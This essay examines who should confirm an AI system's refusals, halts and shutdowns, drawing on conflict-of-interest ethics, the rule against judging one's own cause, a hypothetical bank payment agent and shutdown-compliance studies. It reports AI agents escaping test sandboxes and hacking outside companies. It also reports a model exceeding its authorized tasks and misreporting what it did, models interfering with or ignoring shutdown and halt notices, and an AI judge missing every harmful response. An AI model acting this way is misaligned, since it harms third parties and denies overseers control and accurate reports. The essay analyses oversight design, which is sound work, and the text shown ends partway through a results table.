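# Who should confirm an AI system's refusals and shutdowns: self-confirmation, conflict of interest and independent review

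## Refusals, halts and shutdowns, and who confirms them

An AI chatbot may decline to answer a question, an AI agent may stop partway through a task, and a company or government may switch an AI system off. Each of these is a *stop decision*, a decision that an AI system will not begin, continue or resume an activity.

*Confirmation* is the decision, made after a stop, about whether the stop was justified and should stand. The party that stopped often makes this decision itself. For example, a chatbot's filter may check the same question again, or a company that paused a project may test its own repairs and then restart it. AI law contains little on whether an outside party should decide instead. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of them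 states in full when operation may resume.

### Four kinds of stop decision

In a *refusal*, the system itself declines a request or an action. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers (programs that sort requests by their content) in front of the model. Perez describes how these classifiers diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This was a mild form of refusal, since the user could still get an answer.

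In a *halt*, a running system suspends its own work. In May 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for safety, gave Google's Gemini model a hacking exercise about a fictional company. The model had internet access that it should not have had. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Gemini broke into three real companies, once by guessing a password and twice with login details from public records, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage.

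A *shutdown* comes from outside the system, imposed by a person, a company or an authority. Three days after the public release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to that model and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Perez, the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A company that pauses the training of its own models also imposes a shutdown in this sense.

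In a *withheld release*, the activity never starts. OpenAI had planned to launch a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Outside pressure can also delay a release, as when OpenAI held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request and, by Perez's account, under protest.

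### Five roles in a stop

Somebody has to notice the problem, decide to stop, carry out the stop, confirm it and permit a restart. When a chatbot declines to answer a question, software may do nearly all of this in an instant, so the separate roles are easy to overlook until a handoff between them fails.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) was in a training run that should have kept it off the live internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, explains that the agent reached a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. According to OpenAI's own report, as retold in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses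 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run then failed to stop automatically. Confusion followed about whether it should have stopped, and OpenAI ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, and ruled out any further training of the model involved. So one incident led to three decisions: to halt the run, to pause other work, and to end one model's training permanently. A person could reasonably accept one of these and dispute another.

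OpenAI kept the last two roles, confirmation and restart. Its stated condition for resuming was to validate the repair and do more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weak points). It had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. They found weaknesses, including ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed them. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23.

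These tests were more than a formality, given what they found, but OpenAI wrote the condition, ran the tests, judged the results and gave the permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found separate vulnerabilities in other parts of OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

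The table shows who held each role in four of these cases.

| Role | A chatbot refuses (Fable 5) | An agent halts (Gemini) | A company pauses training (OpenAI, September 2026) | A government orders a shutdown (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem | Classifier | Gemini | Automated monitor, then a human reviewer | US government, pointing to a demonstrated way round the safeguards |
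| Decides to stop | Classifier, as Anthropic set it up | Gemini | OpenAI | US Commerce Department |
| Carries out the stop | Anthropic's software | Gemini | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Confirms the stop | The same classifier, if the user asks again | Google | OpenAI | US government, over Anthropic's objections |
| Can permit restart | Anthropic, by changing the classifier | Google | OpenAI | US government |

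The government order is the only case in which one organisation made the decision and another had to carry it out, and it led to a public dispute. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. Perez sees the dispute as mainly about who should have the final say on the model's safety. He treats this as a design question for any stop, along with what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority, and what evidence is enough. Anyone reviewing a stop afterwards needs answers to the same questions, especially the one about evidence, because they can't judge the stop without a standard.

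### A payment agent and two levels of self-confirmation

A simpler, imaginary case is a bank that uses an AI agent to examine outgoing payments and refuse those that look like fraud or error. The agent refuses 10,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them wrongly. After each refusal, it repeats its own check on the payment and records the refusal as "confirmed" if the result is the same. If the payment run as a whole looks faulty, the agent can also halt it, and then no customer's money leaves the bank.

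The bank is the *operator*, meaning the company or agency that runs the system and can start or stop it day to day.

*Self-confirmation* is confirmation by the party that made the stop decision or whose conduct the decision concerns. The agent's repeated check is self-confirmation by the AI system. If the bank's fraud department then looks through the day's refusals and declares them sound, that is self-confirmation by the operator, because the bank chose the agent, set its thresholds and has to deal with the customers whose payments the agent blocked.

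OpenAI's restart and Google's verdict on Gemini both belong at the operator level. ETV Bharat reports that Google held that the model had not acted against its training, and that the company did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini made the halt, but Google was judging its own product when it decided that the halt reflected well on the safeguards. An outsider might have weighed the same facts differently, since the model had already entered three companies' systems before it stopped.

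It is important to keep the two levels apart, because a remedy for one can leave the other untouched. If the bank switches off the repeated check and has employees examine the refusals, the agent no longer confirms itself, but the bank still does. If an outside auditor inspects the bank once a year while the agent goes on re-running its check every day, the operator faces some scrutiny and the daily confirmations are as weak or as strong as before. Evidence does not carry over either. An experiment on whether a model repeats its own mistakes gives no information about a bank manager's motives, and a company's commercial interest in restarting is no measure of a classifier's error rate. Self-confirmation may be biased at either level, but the reasons would differ. (A government that rules on its own shutdown order also confirms itself, and there the remedies belong to administrative law.)

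### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which helps to answer whether the agent's second check is a review at all. They found that many writers on management and on AI use the two words interchangeably, and proposed separate meanings. Control is operational, happens before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people an incentive to prevent the next one. On this account, shutdown procedures are control, while a right to appeal an automated judgment to a human is remedial oversight.

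Stop decisions divide in the same way, into control and oversight. *Operational control* is the power to run, stop and restart a system in real time. The bank needs this power because a fraudulent payment may leave within seconds. A *reviewer* is whoever confirms, changes or lifts a stop decision after it was made. Reviewing is oversight, and the reviewer doesn't need access to the system's controls, but does need someone with access to act on the ruling. For example, if the reviewer finds that a payment should have gone out, the bank still has to send it. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that preventive oversight always ultimately depends on control.

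Legal usage does not always follow Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control. The EU AI Act's article on human oversight requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but pressing that button is control in their terms.

The agent's second check also counts as control. Manheim and Homewood discuss a close parallel, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer and can filter out an unacceptable answer along the way. They treat the whole model as the relevant system and count the filter as a control within it, even though the filtering looks like an after-the-fact check. Likewise, the bank agent's second check is inside the system whose refusal it is supposed to confirm.

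This depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary is partly a management decision. An automated production line with human quality inspectors can count as two parts, one overseeing the other, or as a single system that includes people. A bank could likewise draw the line around the first check alone and call the second one oversight. They answer that the organisation must state what its supervision is for and how it achieves that, and that oversight is worthless unless it can detect failures. This seems the right test for the bank, which would have to show that the second check, whatever it is called, catches wrong refusals that the first check let stand. Human involvement does not guarantee this, and Manheim and Homewood also warn about people whose only function in an automated process is to approve what the computer has already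 decided.

### Wrongful stops and missed stops

A *wrongful stop* is one that should not have been made, and a *missed stop* is one that should have been made but was not. Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But anyone may press the button, so someone can also press it without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders who were safe.

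At the bank, the 1,000 wrongful refusals a day mainly affect customers and the people they were trying to pay, such as landlords and suppliers. The bank receives complaints and perhaps loses some accounts. A missed stop, where the agent lets a fraudulent payment through, costs the account holder money, or the bank if it has to give a refund. Some of these errors can be repaired. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks that discover a fraud late but still in time to reverse the transaction. A wrongly refused payment can go out the next day, though the deadline may have passed by then. The stakes are higher when the agent can halt the whole run, because a wrongful halt delays every customer's payment and a missed one may let the same fault through thousands of times.

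The party that decides whether to stop an AI system is often not the one harmed by a wrong decision. Anthropic and its users bore the consequences of the Commerce Department's order, whether or not it was justified. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had failed to stop them, and Hugging Face had to detect and end the intrusion itself without knowing where it came from.

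The two errors also differ in how easy they are to find. The bank's agent re-examines only payments that it refused, so it never reviews a fraudulent payment that it allowed. Records of AI incidents have the opposite gap, because a collection of harms will contain few cases in which a system stopped for no good reason and a customer went without. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and no stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that he kept. Not all of these incidents were avoidable, since in some of them nobody had the means to stop the system. The figure also cannot be used to estimate how common wrongful stops are.

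Reviewers can make both errors too. A reviewer who lifted all 10,000 of the day's refusals would free 1,000 legitimate payments but also release 9,000 bad ones, while one who upheld them all would leave 1,000 customers without their payments. If the agent's second check always gives the same result as its first, it upholds them all too, and the bank will record 10,000 refusals as confirmed, including the 1,000 wrong ones.

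## Whether confirming one's own refusal is a conflict of interest

The bank's agent might uphold all 10,000 of its own refusals because its second check repeats the mistakes of its first, which can happen even if nobody benefits. But the agent, or the bank that runs it, might also be better off if the refusals stand. In that case, the objection to self-confirmation is that the agent has a conflict of interest.

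### What a conflict of interest is

Much of the careful writing on conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often take money from companies whose products they assess. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, published in 2009 by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a piece of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

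The committee drew on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), in which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have this influence. In both versions, the situation itself creates the conflict, whether or not the interest sways anyone, so pointing it out does not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

Michael Davis holds in *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board* that a conflict of interest exists when someone who is supposed to judge on another's behalf has a connection, commitment or interest that makes him less likely to judge correctly. At the bank, the primary interest is getting each payment decision right. The secondary interests are the bank's refunds, fees, reputation and the cost of answering complaints.

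The committee rejects two replies that people with a conflict often give: that money would never sway them, and that others should look at the decision itself instead of the decider's finances. Outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Many of the people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was right, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Many decisions are also close calls, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who decided. OpenAI's restart of training in October 2026 is an example. The company may well have been right, but outsiders had little besides its own account to judge by.

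The committee also separates conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which someone owes two duties and can fulfil only one. A bank that has to choose between blocking more fraud and delaying fewer rent payments has a duty to both groups of customers. An outside reviewer would face the same hard choice. The bank has a conflict of interest only if it stands to gain or lose from the decision itself.

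### The rule against judging one's own cause

The law has an older and blunter rule, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "nobody should be the judge in their own case". A version appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's code. The leading English precedent is *Bonham's Case* (1610), about a college of physicians that could fine or imprison people who practised without a licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college's censors were "judges, ministers, and parties" at the same time. The college apparently also kept part of the fines. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that a state had violated a man's constitutional rights by trying him before a judge who stood to gain financially from convicting him.

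The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces how people have stretched the rule against judging one's own case beyond its core, where the judge is a named party. Courts have applied it to judges with a direct financial interest, then to judges whose friends or relatives have one, and in the broadest versions to any judge who merely appears to have an interest. Vermeule also quotes Thomas Hobbes's reason for the rule, which is that an arbitrator who gains from one side's victory has taken a bribe, "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe", and that nobody can be obliged to trust him.

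A bank that rules on its own refusals resembles the college of physicians more than the judge in Ohio, because the benefit goes to the institution rather than directly to the employee who decides. These rules also belong to public law, so a private company does not break them by reviewing its own AI system. Anyone who wants to hold the company to the same standard has to argue that it should apply.

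### The argument in four steps

The argument against self-confirmation goes as follows.

1. Confirming a stop decision is a judgment on which other people rely.
2. A party with a stake in the result should not make such a judgment.
3. The AI system that made the stop, or its operator, has a stake in the result.
4. So neither the system nor its operator should confirm the stop.

Premise 1 holds for most, but not all, of the stops that people argue about. Detecting fraud takes judgment, but if the bank's agent refuses every payment to accounts on a fixed list, confirming a refusal means looking up the account number again, which takes hardly any judgment that an interest could distort. Davis's definition does not apply if the bank repeats the check only to tune its software, because the bank is then judging for itself and no one else relies on the result. But once it writes to a customer that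 it has reviewed and upheld the refusal, the customer relies on that review, and so does the landlord who is waiting for the rent.

Premise 2 rests mainly on evidence about people. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied both public statements and private judgments, and concluded that affiliation with an interested party easily influences people's judgments. They suggest that if an auditor argues that a client should keep her firm because she can improve the client's chances of success, those arguments come to mind more easily when she reports on whether the client's business is viable. Likewise, a fraud manager who has spent a year defending the agent to the bank's directors will have its merits fresh in mind when he reviews its refusals. The Institute of Medicine committee adds that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that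 people may not notice the influence. A reviewer's good faith is therefore not much protection.

This is a good reason to be cautious about interested reviewers, but it does not show that they should never review, since the alternatives may be worse.

### Whether an AI system has a stake

One objection to premise 3 is that an AI system has no interests. The conflicts of interest described in the medical literature involve money, promotion and favours, and the bank's agent can't benefit from any of these. On this view, the agent could be wrong when it confirms its own refusal, as a faulty smoke alarm can be when it tests itself, but it couldn't be corrupt.

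The blogger elmerdata replies in *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?* that a conflict of interest doesn't depend on the model wanting anything. If training and selection reward continued use, the system has a structural stake in every decision that affects that use. Institutions disqualify people in that position without first determining their private intentions. The Institute of Medicine committee likewise declines to examine motives.

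Another reply is that an AI system cannot finish its task once someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to keep running. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) lists theoretical work from 2008 onwards suggesting that capable agents may resist shutdown for such reasons. The Financial Express reports that in September 2026 Knecht and colleagues found AI models interfering with shutdowns in controlled experiments, though these do not show that systems in ordinary use would do so. Biyani and colleagues found that seven recent models obeyed most authorised requests to stop, failing to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases across three groups of tasks. In some of these cases the model put its unfinished task first, although Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason does not establish its motive.

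These replies weaken the objection, but much of it still stands. The Institute of Medicine committee relies on common experience and social science about how people behave when it treats a doctor's consulting fees as a risk. But the evidence about AI systems is recent and differs widely between models. On one group of tasks in Biyani and colleagues' tests, one model failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of cases, while four others failed in 1.1 per cent or fewer. So it would be a mistake to infer from one system's behaviour that another has a stake in the outcome.

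Developers can also train against such a stake. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists behaviours intended for Anthropic's Claude models, including not undermining the ability of legitimate principals (the people and organisations entitled to instruct the model) to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. There is also a theoretical case for deference. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) starts from the result that an agent uncertain about what people want has an incentive to defer to their judgment. It then shows that deference can break down when several agents interact, even if each would defer on its own.

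Whether the bank's agent has a stake therefore depends on how the bank uses the results of the reviews. Suppose the bank retrains the agent every month and counts each overturned refusal as a mistake. An agent that reviews its own refusals can then get a perfect score by never overturning one, and the training will push it to do so. This incentive disappears if the bank instead trains the agent on independently verified cases of fraud and ignores the agent's own confirmations when deciding whether to keep it. The second check may still be poor, but it would be hard to call it self-interested. Premise 3 is thus true of only some AI systems, and one can often tell which by asking whether confirmations affect training, scoring or replacement.

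### The operator's stake

The operator's stake is much easier to establish, because companies have revenue, costs and reputations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly evaluate the AI systems they build, for the same structural reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts and pharmaceutical firms cannot approve their own drugs. It grants that some AI companies have published sophisticated and transparent evaluations of their own models. The objection is that the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity. (The paper also offers a method of independent evaluation to fill the gap, so its writers have something to gain from this conclusion too.)

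Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, cites a press report that OpenAI's safety staff warned about a plan to allow adult content for age-verified users and that the company went ahead anyway. He offers this as an illustration, not as evidence, because it comes from a single source. It shows how a company can overrule its own safety staff when one organisation makes both the commercial decision and the safety judgment and nobody outside has a say, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's decision was wrong.

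An operator's stake can also affect the system's own decisions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of whether companies that have invested heavily in AI agents may expect the agents to serve their commercial interests to some degree. If so, an agent with no interests of its own could still favour its operator when it confirms a refusal. A bank, for example, would only have to set the threshold of the second check so that doubtful refusals stand.

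Premise 3 is nearly always true of the operator, at least when the stop is large enough to affect income or reputation. So an argument against letting companies confirm their own stops can succeed even if AI systems have no stake in anything.

### Which way the bias runs

A reviewer with a stake in the outcome often has an incentive to uphold an AI system's refusal rather than to keep the system running. If the bank has to refund fraud victims but owes nothing to a customer whose rent arrives late, it saves money when its agent is strict and its reviewers agree with the agent. The bank also admits an error every time it overturns a refusal. A similar incentive may have influenced Google's favourable verdict on Gemini's halts.

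Shutdowns usually create the opposite incentive. A shutdown ends the system's task and may cut off the operator's revenue, so the system and the operator can both gain from a finding that it was unnecessary or that the repairs are good enough. OpenAI was in this position when it decided to resume training. Anthropic's objections to the Commerce Department's order also matched its commercial interest, though that does not make them wrong.

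Parties with a stake in a decision sometimes overcorrect for it. Vermeule recounts the debate at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 over whether members of Congress should set their own pay. Roger Sherman feared they would set it too low, which Vermeule explains as a worry that public pressure would make them overcorrect. An AI company under similar pressure might keep a harmless system switched off to look responsible.

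An outsider therefore has to work out what the operator gains in each case, because always trusting it a little less when it wants to restart won't correct for self-interest. They can also give extra weight to decisions that go against the operator's interest. A bank that overturns hundreds of its own refusals, or a company that extends its own pause, provides better evidence than one that clears itself.

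### Sawaf's claim that self-governance is incoherent

Sawaf goes further than the four-step argument. He holds that governance exercised by the governed party is not governance, however well it works. A party can perform some activities on itself. A self-driving car still carries its passengers, and a selfie is still a photograph. But he groups governance with refereeing, licensing, auditing and adjudication, which all require one party to act and another to judge. In his view, a football team that officiates at its own match is not refereeing, and drivers who issue their own licences are not licensed.

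On this view, it does not matter whether the AI system or its operator has a stake. Sawaf argues that no one would have achieved governance even if a system checked its outputs perfectly against its own principles. First, the check and the system can share errors even when no one has a stake. Second, even a highly capable check can be unable to verify its own work independently.

Professions that discipline their own members look like a counterexample. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a US state board could investigate doctors, have them charged, rule on the charges and suspend their licences. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that combining these powers necessarily created an unconstitutional risk of bias. But Sawaf argues that institutions which call themselves self-governing spread authority across roles outside the governed entity and work under external oversight. That seems right about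 the medical board. Its members ruled on other doctors' conduct, and a doctor could challenge the board in court.

The answer does not work for judges who rule on their own recusal (withdrawal from a case because of bias or interest). US law requires federal judges to withdraw when their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". According to Vermeule, a judge accused of bias decides the motion herself, and higher courts review her ruling only deferentially. On the Supreme Court, each Justice decides alone and nobody can review the decision. *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal* examines one such decision, in which Justice Antonin Scalia sat in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* despite earlier comments on legal questions that seemed to bear on the case. Even if he should have withdrawn, his decision about himself was a real one with legal effect, so self-judgment of this kind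 is not a contradiction in terms, though it may be unfair.

Vermeule also gives a sporting example, which complicates Sawaf's comparison with a football team. Early rounds of local tennis tournaments often have no referee, because referees cost too much, so each player calls the balls that land on their own side. Those calls count, and the match has a winner. The arrangement works as far as it does because both players make calls and either can retaliate against a cheat. But it is fragile, and Vermeule expects self-serving calls to become more common towards the end of a match. The bank's customers have less protection than a tennis player because they make no calls of their own and so can't retaliate in this way.

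Even if Sawaf were right about the word "governance", the bank would still have to show that its second check catches wrong refusals. His point about verification is stronger, and it does not depend on self-governance being incoherent. A customer who reads that the bank has confirmed a refusal cannot tell how good the check was, and the bank's own assurance adds little. This supports some form of outside checking, and Sawaf proposes an external layer that would judge an AI system's behaviour while the system runs.

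### What impartiality costs

Vermeule attacks premise 2 from the opposite direction. He calls the rule against judging one's own cause a misleading half-truth, because public law ignores it so often. Legislators set their own salaries and in many places draw their own districts. Many agencies decide cases they brought themselves, under rules they wrote. In his view, showing that an arrangement makes someone a judge in their own cause is never enough to condemn it. One also has to ask whether the conflict can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

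Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable. Vermeule cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who points out that unless appeals go on forever, somebody has the last word and is in effect ruling on whether their own view is acceptable. The same would be true of any final reviewer of AI stops. But this does little to justify giving the operator the last word, because it leaves open whether the final reviewer should be a party whose income depends on the answer.

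Every available reviewer may have some interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators of AI can have financial, political or ideological conflicts, and that disclosure and recusal can manage only the financial ones. Political and ideological conflicts are also harder to identify. Courts handle the extreme case with the rule of necessity. Bayer (2007) explains in *The Rule of Necessity* that judges may hear a case despite a disqualifying interest if virtually every available judge shares it and nobody could hear the case otherwise. Vermeule doubts that this is always necessary, since the case could simply not go ahead. Forgoing review of a stopped AI system is not neutral, however, because the stop then either stays in force or lapses.

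So step 4 follows from the first three premises only if we also assume that a better-placed reviewer exists and that the benefits of handing over the decision outweigh the drawbacks.

Vermeule discusses several drawbacks, and most of them have a counterpart in stop decisions. The first are expense and delay. Outside review of the bank's 10,000 daily refusals, at five minutes each, would occupy about a hundred people full time. Another is the loss of expertise, since the people with a stake in a decision often know the most about it. An operator knows its system's history and quirks. Although it criticizes self-evaluation, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* concedes that regulators rarely have the domain expertise to design evaluation criteria.

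Impartial review can also reduce independence, because whoever controls a decision about an institution may use that power to control the institution in other ways. Madison and Hamilton opposed letting the states pay members of Congress for this reason. A government that could lift or extend any stop would likewise gain leverage over AI companies on matters unrelated to safety. The last drawback Vermeule lists is the loss of what he calls institutional energy, the motivation to act at all. An operator that expects an outsider to question every stop might order fewer of them and miss more that are needed, though this is speculative because nobody has measured the effect for AI systems.

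Rule designers can sometimes leave a decision with an interested party and add another safeguard. The US Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members but requires a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a bare majority to abuse the power. A bank could similarly keep confirming its agent's refusals but require a second employee to agree before it upholds a doubtful one. Disclosing the conflict is easier but less reliable. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which disclosure could make advice worse, because advisers felt free to give more biased advice once they had warned their clients. Telling customers that the bank has reviewed its own decision may likewise do little to improve the review.

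Vermeule's argument is persuasive against premise 2 as an absolute rule, but less so against outside review of AI stops. He recommends adding precautions until the next one would do more harm than good, and that point depends on which checks already exist. Members of Congress set their own pay in public and face elections. A company that privately decides to restart training a powerful model faces far fewer checks, so by Vermeule's own reasoning another precaution is more useful there. The bank falls between these two cases, because its customers at least notice when their payments fail to arrive and can complain or leave.

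A more defensible version of premise 2 is that a party with a stake should not have the only say when a better-placed reviewer is reasonably available. Under that version, the bank can confirm routine refusals itself as long as someone else can check them, but an operator needs a much better reason to rule alone on a shutdown that threatens its main product.

### Could a system recuse itself?

elmerdata finds three difficulties with training an AI system to step aside, as a judge should, when it has a conflict of interest. First, recusal works for human reviewers because conflicts are unevenly spread among them, so a panel can lose one member and carry on, but copies of one model may all share the same conflict. Second, if the rule relies on the system to report its own conflict, it requires trusting the system on the very point in doubt. Third, a capable system could exploit the rule by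 stepping aside when it expects a more favourable reviewer, or by staying when it should leave.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a simpler ability, whether agents withdraw when they see a notice to do so. The agents had to connect to a server and report its free disk space. They had working credentials, and nothing blocked their access. In the test condition, the server displayed a notice that it was a production system, that automated access was prohibited, and that any AI agent should disconnect and report the notice to its operator.

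In a small first experiment, every agent that saw the notice withdrew, and the agents that saw no notice completed the task. Munirathinam then added a claim to the agents' instructions that the owner had authorised the check. OpenAI's GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, but GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code still withdrew every time. Claude Code explicitly gave the server's notice more authority than the claim.

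A larger experiment gave five models 20 trials each, without the authorisation.

| Model | Withdrew after seeing the notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 |

The first four models together withdrew in 82.5 per cent of trials. Munirathinam left Llama out of that figure because it registered the notice in only three trials and produced garbled output in most of the others. None of the agents withdrew in the 176 trials where the notice was milder and was only a request to slow down or take note.

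Agents were less reliable once they had started work. When a notice to halt arrived partway through a longer task, the two OpenAI models did not stop in any of 40 trials. In half of those trials the notice came as a message in the conversation, and the models acknowledged it every time but finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the notice in the server's output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

These results show that some agents will follow a recusal notice, and that developers and operators have to test each model to find out which. The samples are small, and the models are older than those that Biyani and colleagues tested. The study also provides little evidence on whether a system could recognise its own conflict of interest, because the notice told the agents what to do and they had no stake in the server's disk space. An agent that reviews its own refusals has already done the work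 it is judging, so its position may be closer to that of the agents that were mid-task, but nobody has tested this.

Munirathinam also tried a method that did not depend on the agent's cooperation, in which a program outside the model cut off the agent's tools when the halt notice appeared. As designed, it stopped the agents in all 120 trials, compared with 23 per cent when the same models had to stop by themselves. elmerdata recommends the same approach for conflicts of interest, with a list of conflicted decisions that people draw up beforehand and check outside the model.

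Self-confirmation is an easy case for such a list, because the bank's records already show which agent made each refusal. The bank could program its software never to send a refusal back to the agent that made it, so the agent would not have to recognise the conflict. Deciding where to send the refusal instead is harder. Another copy of the same agent would have a different entry in the records, but it would have had whatever training produced the conflict.

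## How much a second look by the same system proves

Even with no conflict of interest, the bank's agent could repeat its first mistake when it checks a refusal. AI models may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a second check can catch chance errors, but not those with a lasting cause, such as having learned in training to treat any payment to a new landlord as suspicious. The value of a confirmation therefore depends on what share of the agent's errors happen by chance.

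### The arithmetic of confirmation

If 900 out of 1,000 of the bank's refusals are right and 100 are wrong, a refusal picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being right before any review. If a reviewer then upholds 855 (95 per cent) of the right refusals, the strength of a confirmation as evidence depends on how many of the 100 wrong refusals the reviewer also upholds.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. If *m* is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer upholds, then:

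Chance that an upheld refusal is right = (0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × *m*)

| Share of wrong refusals upheld (*m*) | Right refusals upheld | Wrong refusals upheld | Chance that an upheld refusal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 80% | 855 | 80 | 91.4% |
| 95% | 855 | 95 | 90.0% |

In the last row, the reviewer upholds right and wrong refusals equally often, so the review gives no information about which refusals were right, however thorough it looks.

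A manager at the bank could easily take a high confirmation rate as a sign of quality and choose the useless reviewer, which upholds 950 refusals out of 1,000, over the best of the three, which upholds 865. In 45 of the 50 cases where the useless reviewer overturns a refusal, it releases a payment that the agent was right to block.

High agreement with people can mislead in the same way. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of how language models treat requests that would shift power between parties, compared an AI judge with human annotators on 60 responses. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators 90 per cent of the time about whether a response was harmful, but it marked none as harmful and so missed all six that the annotators had marked. A program that always answered "not harmful" would have scored the same. The annotators agreed only moderately among themselves, so some of the six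 are open to dispute.

The bank therefore needs to estimate *m* by checking some of the refusals against facts from other sources, such as whether the landlord exists and was expecting the money. It can't get this estimate by counting the agent's confirmations.

### How AI judges rate refusals

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's output, both to compare models and to train them. Pasch (2025) tested whether such judges rate refusals as people do in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*. He took 49,938 comparisons, each involving a single question, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to their question and either pick the better one or declare a tie. He then had two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same pairs of answers.

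A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses then sorted the answers by type. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request may be harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it cannot help, for instance because it has no access to current news.

| | Users | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: share that won | 36% | 46% | 50% |
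| Ethical refusals: share that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals: share that won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Effect of an ethical refusal on the chance of winning | −32 points | −12 points | −23 points |
| Effect of a technical refusal on the chance of winning | −20 points | −20 points | −29 points |

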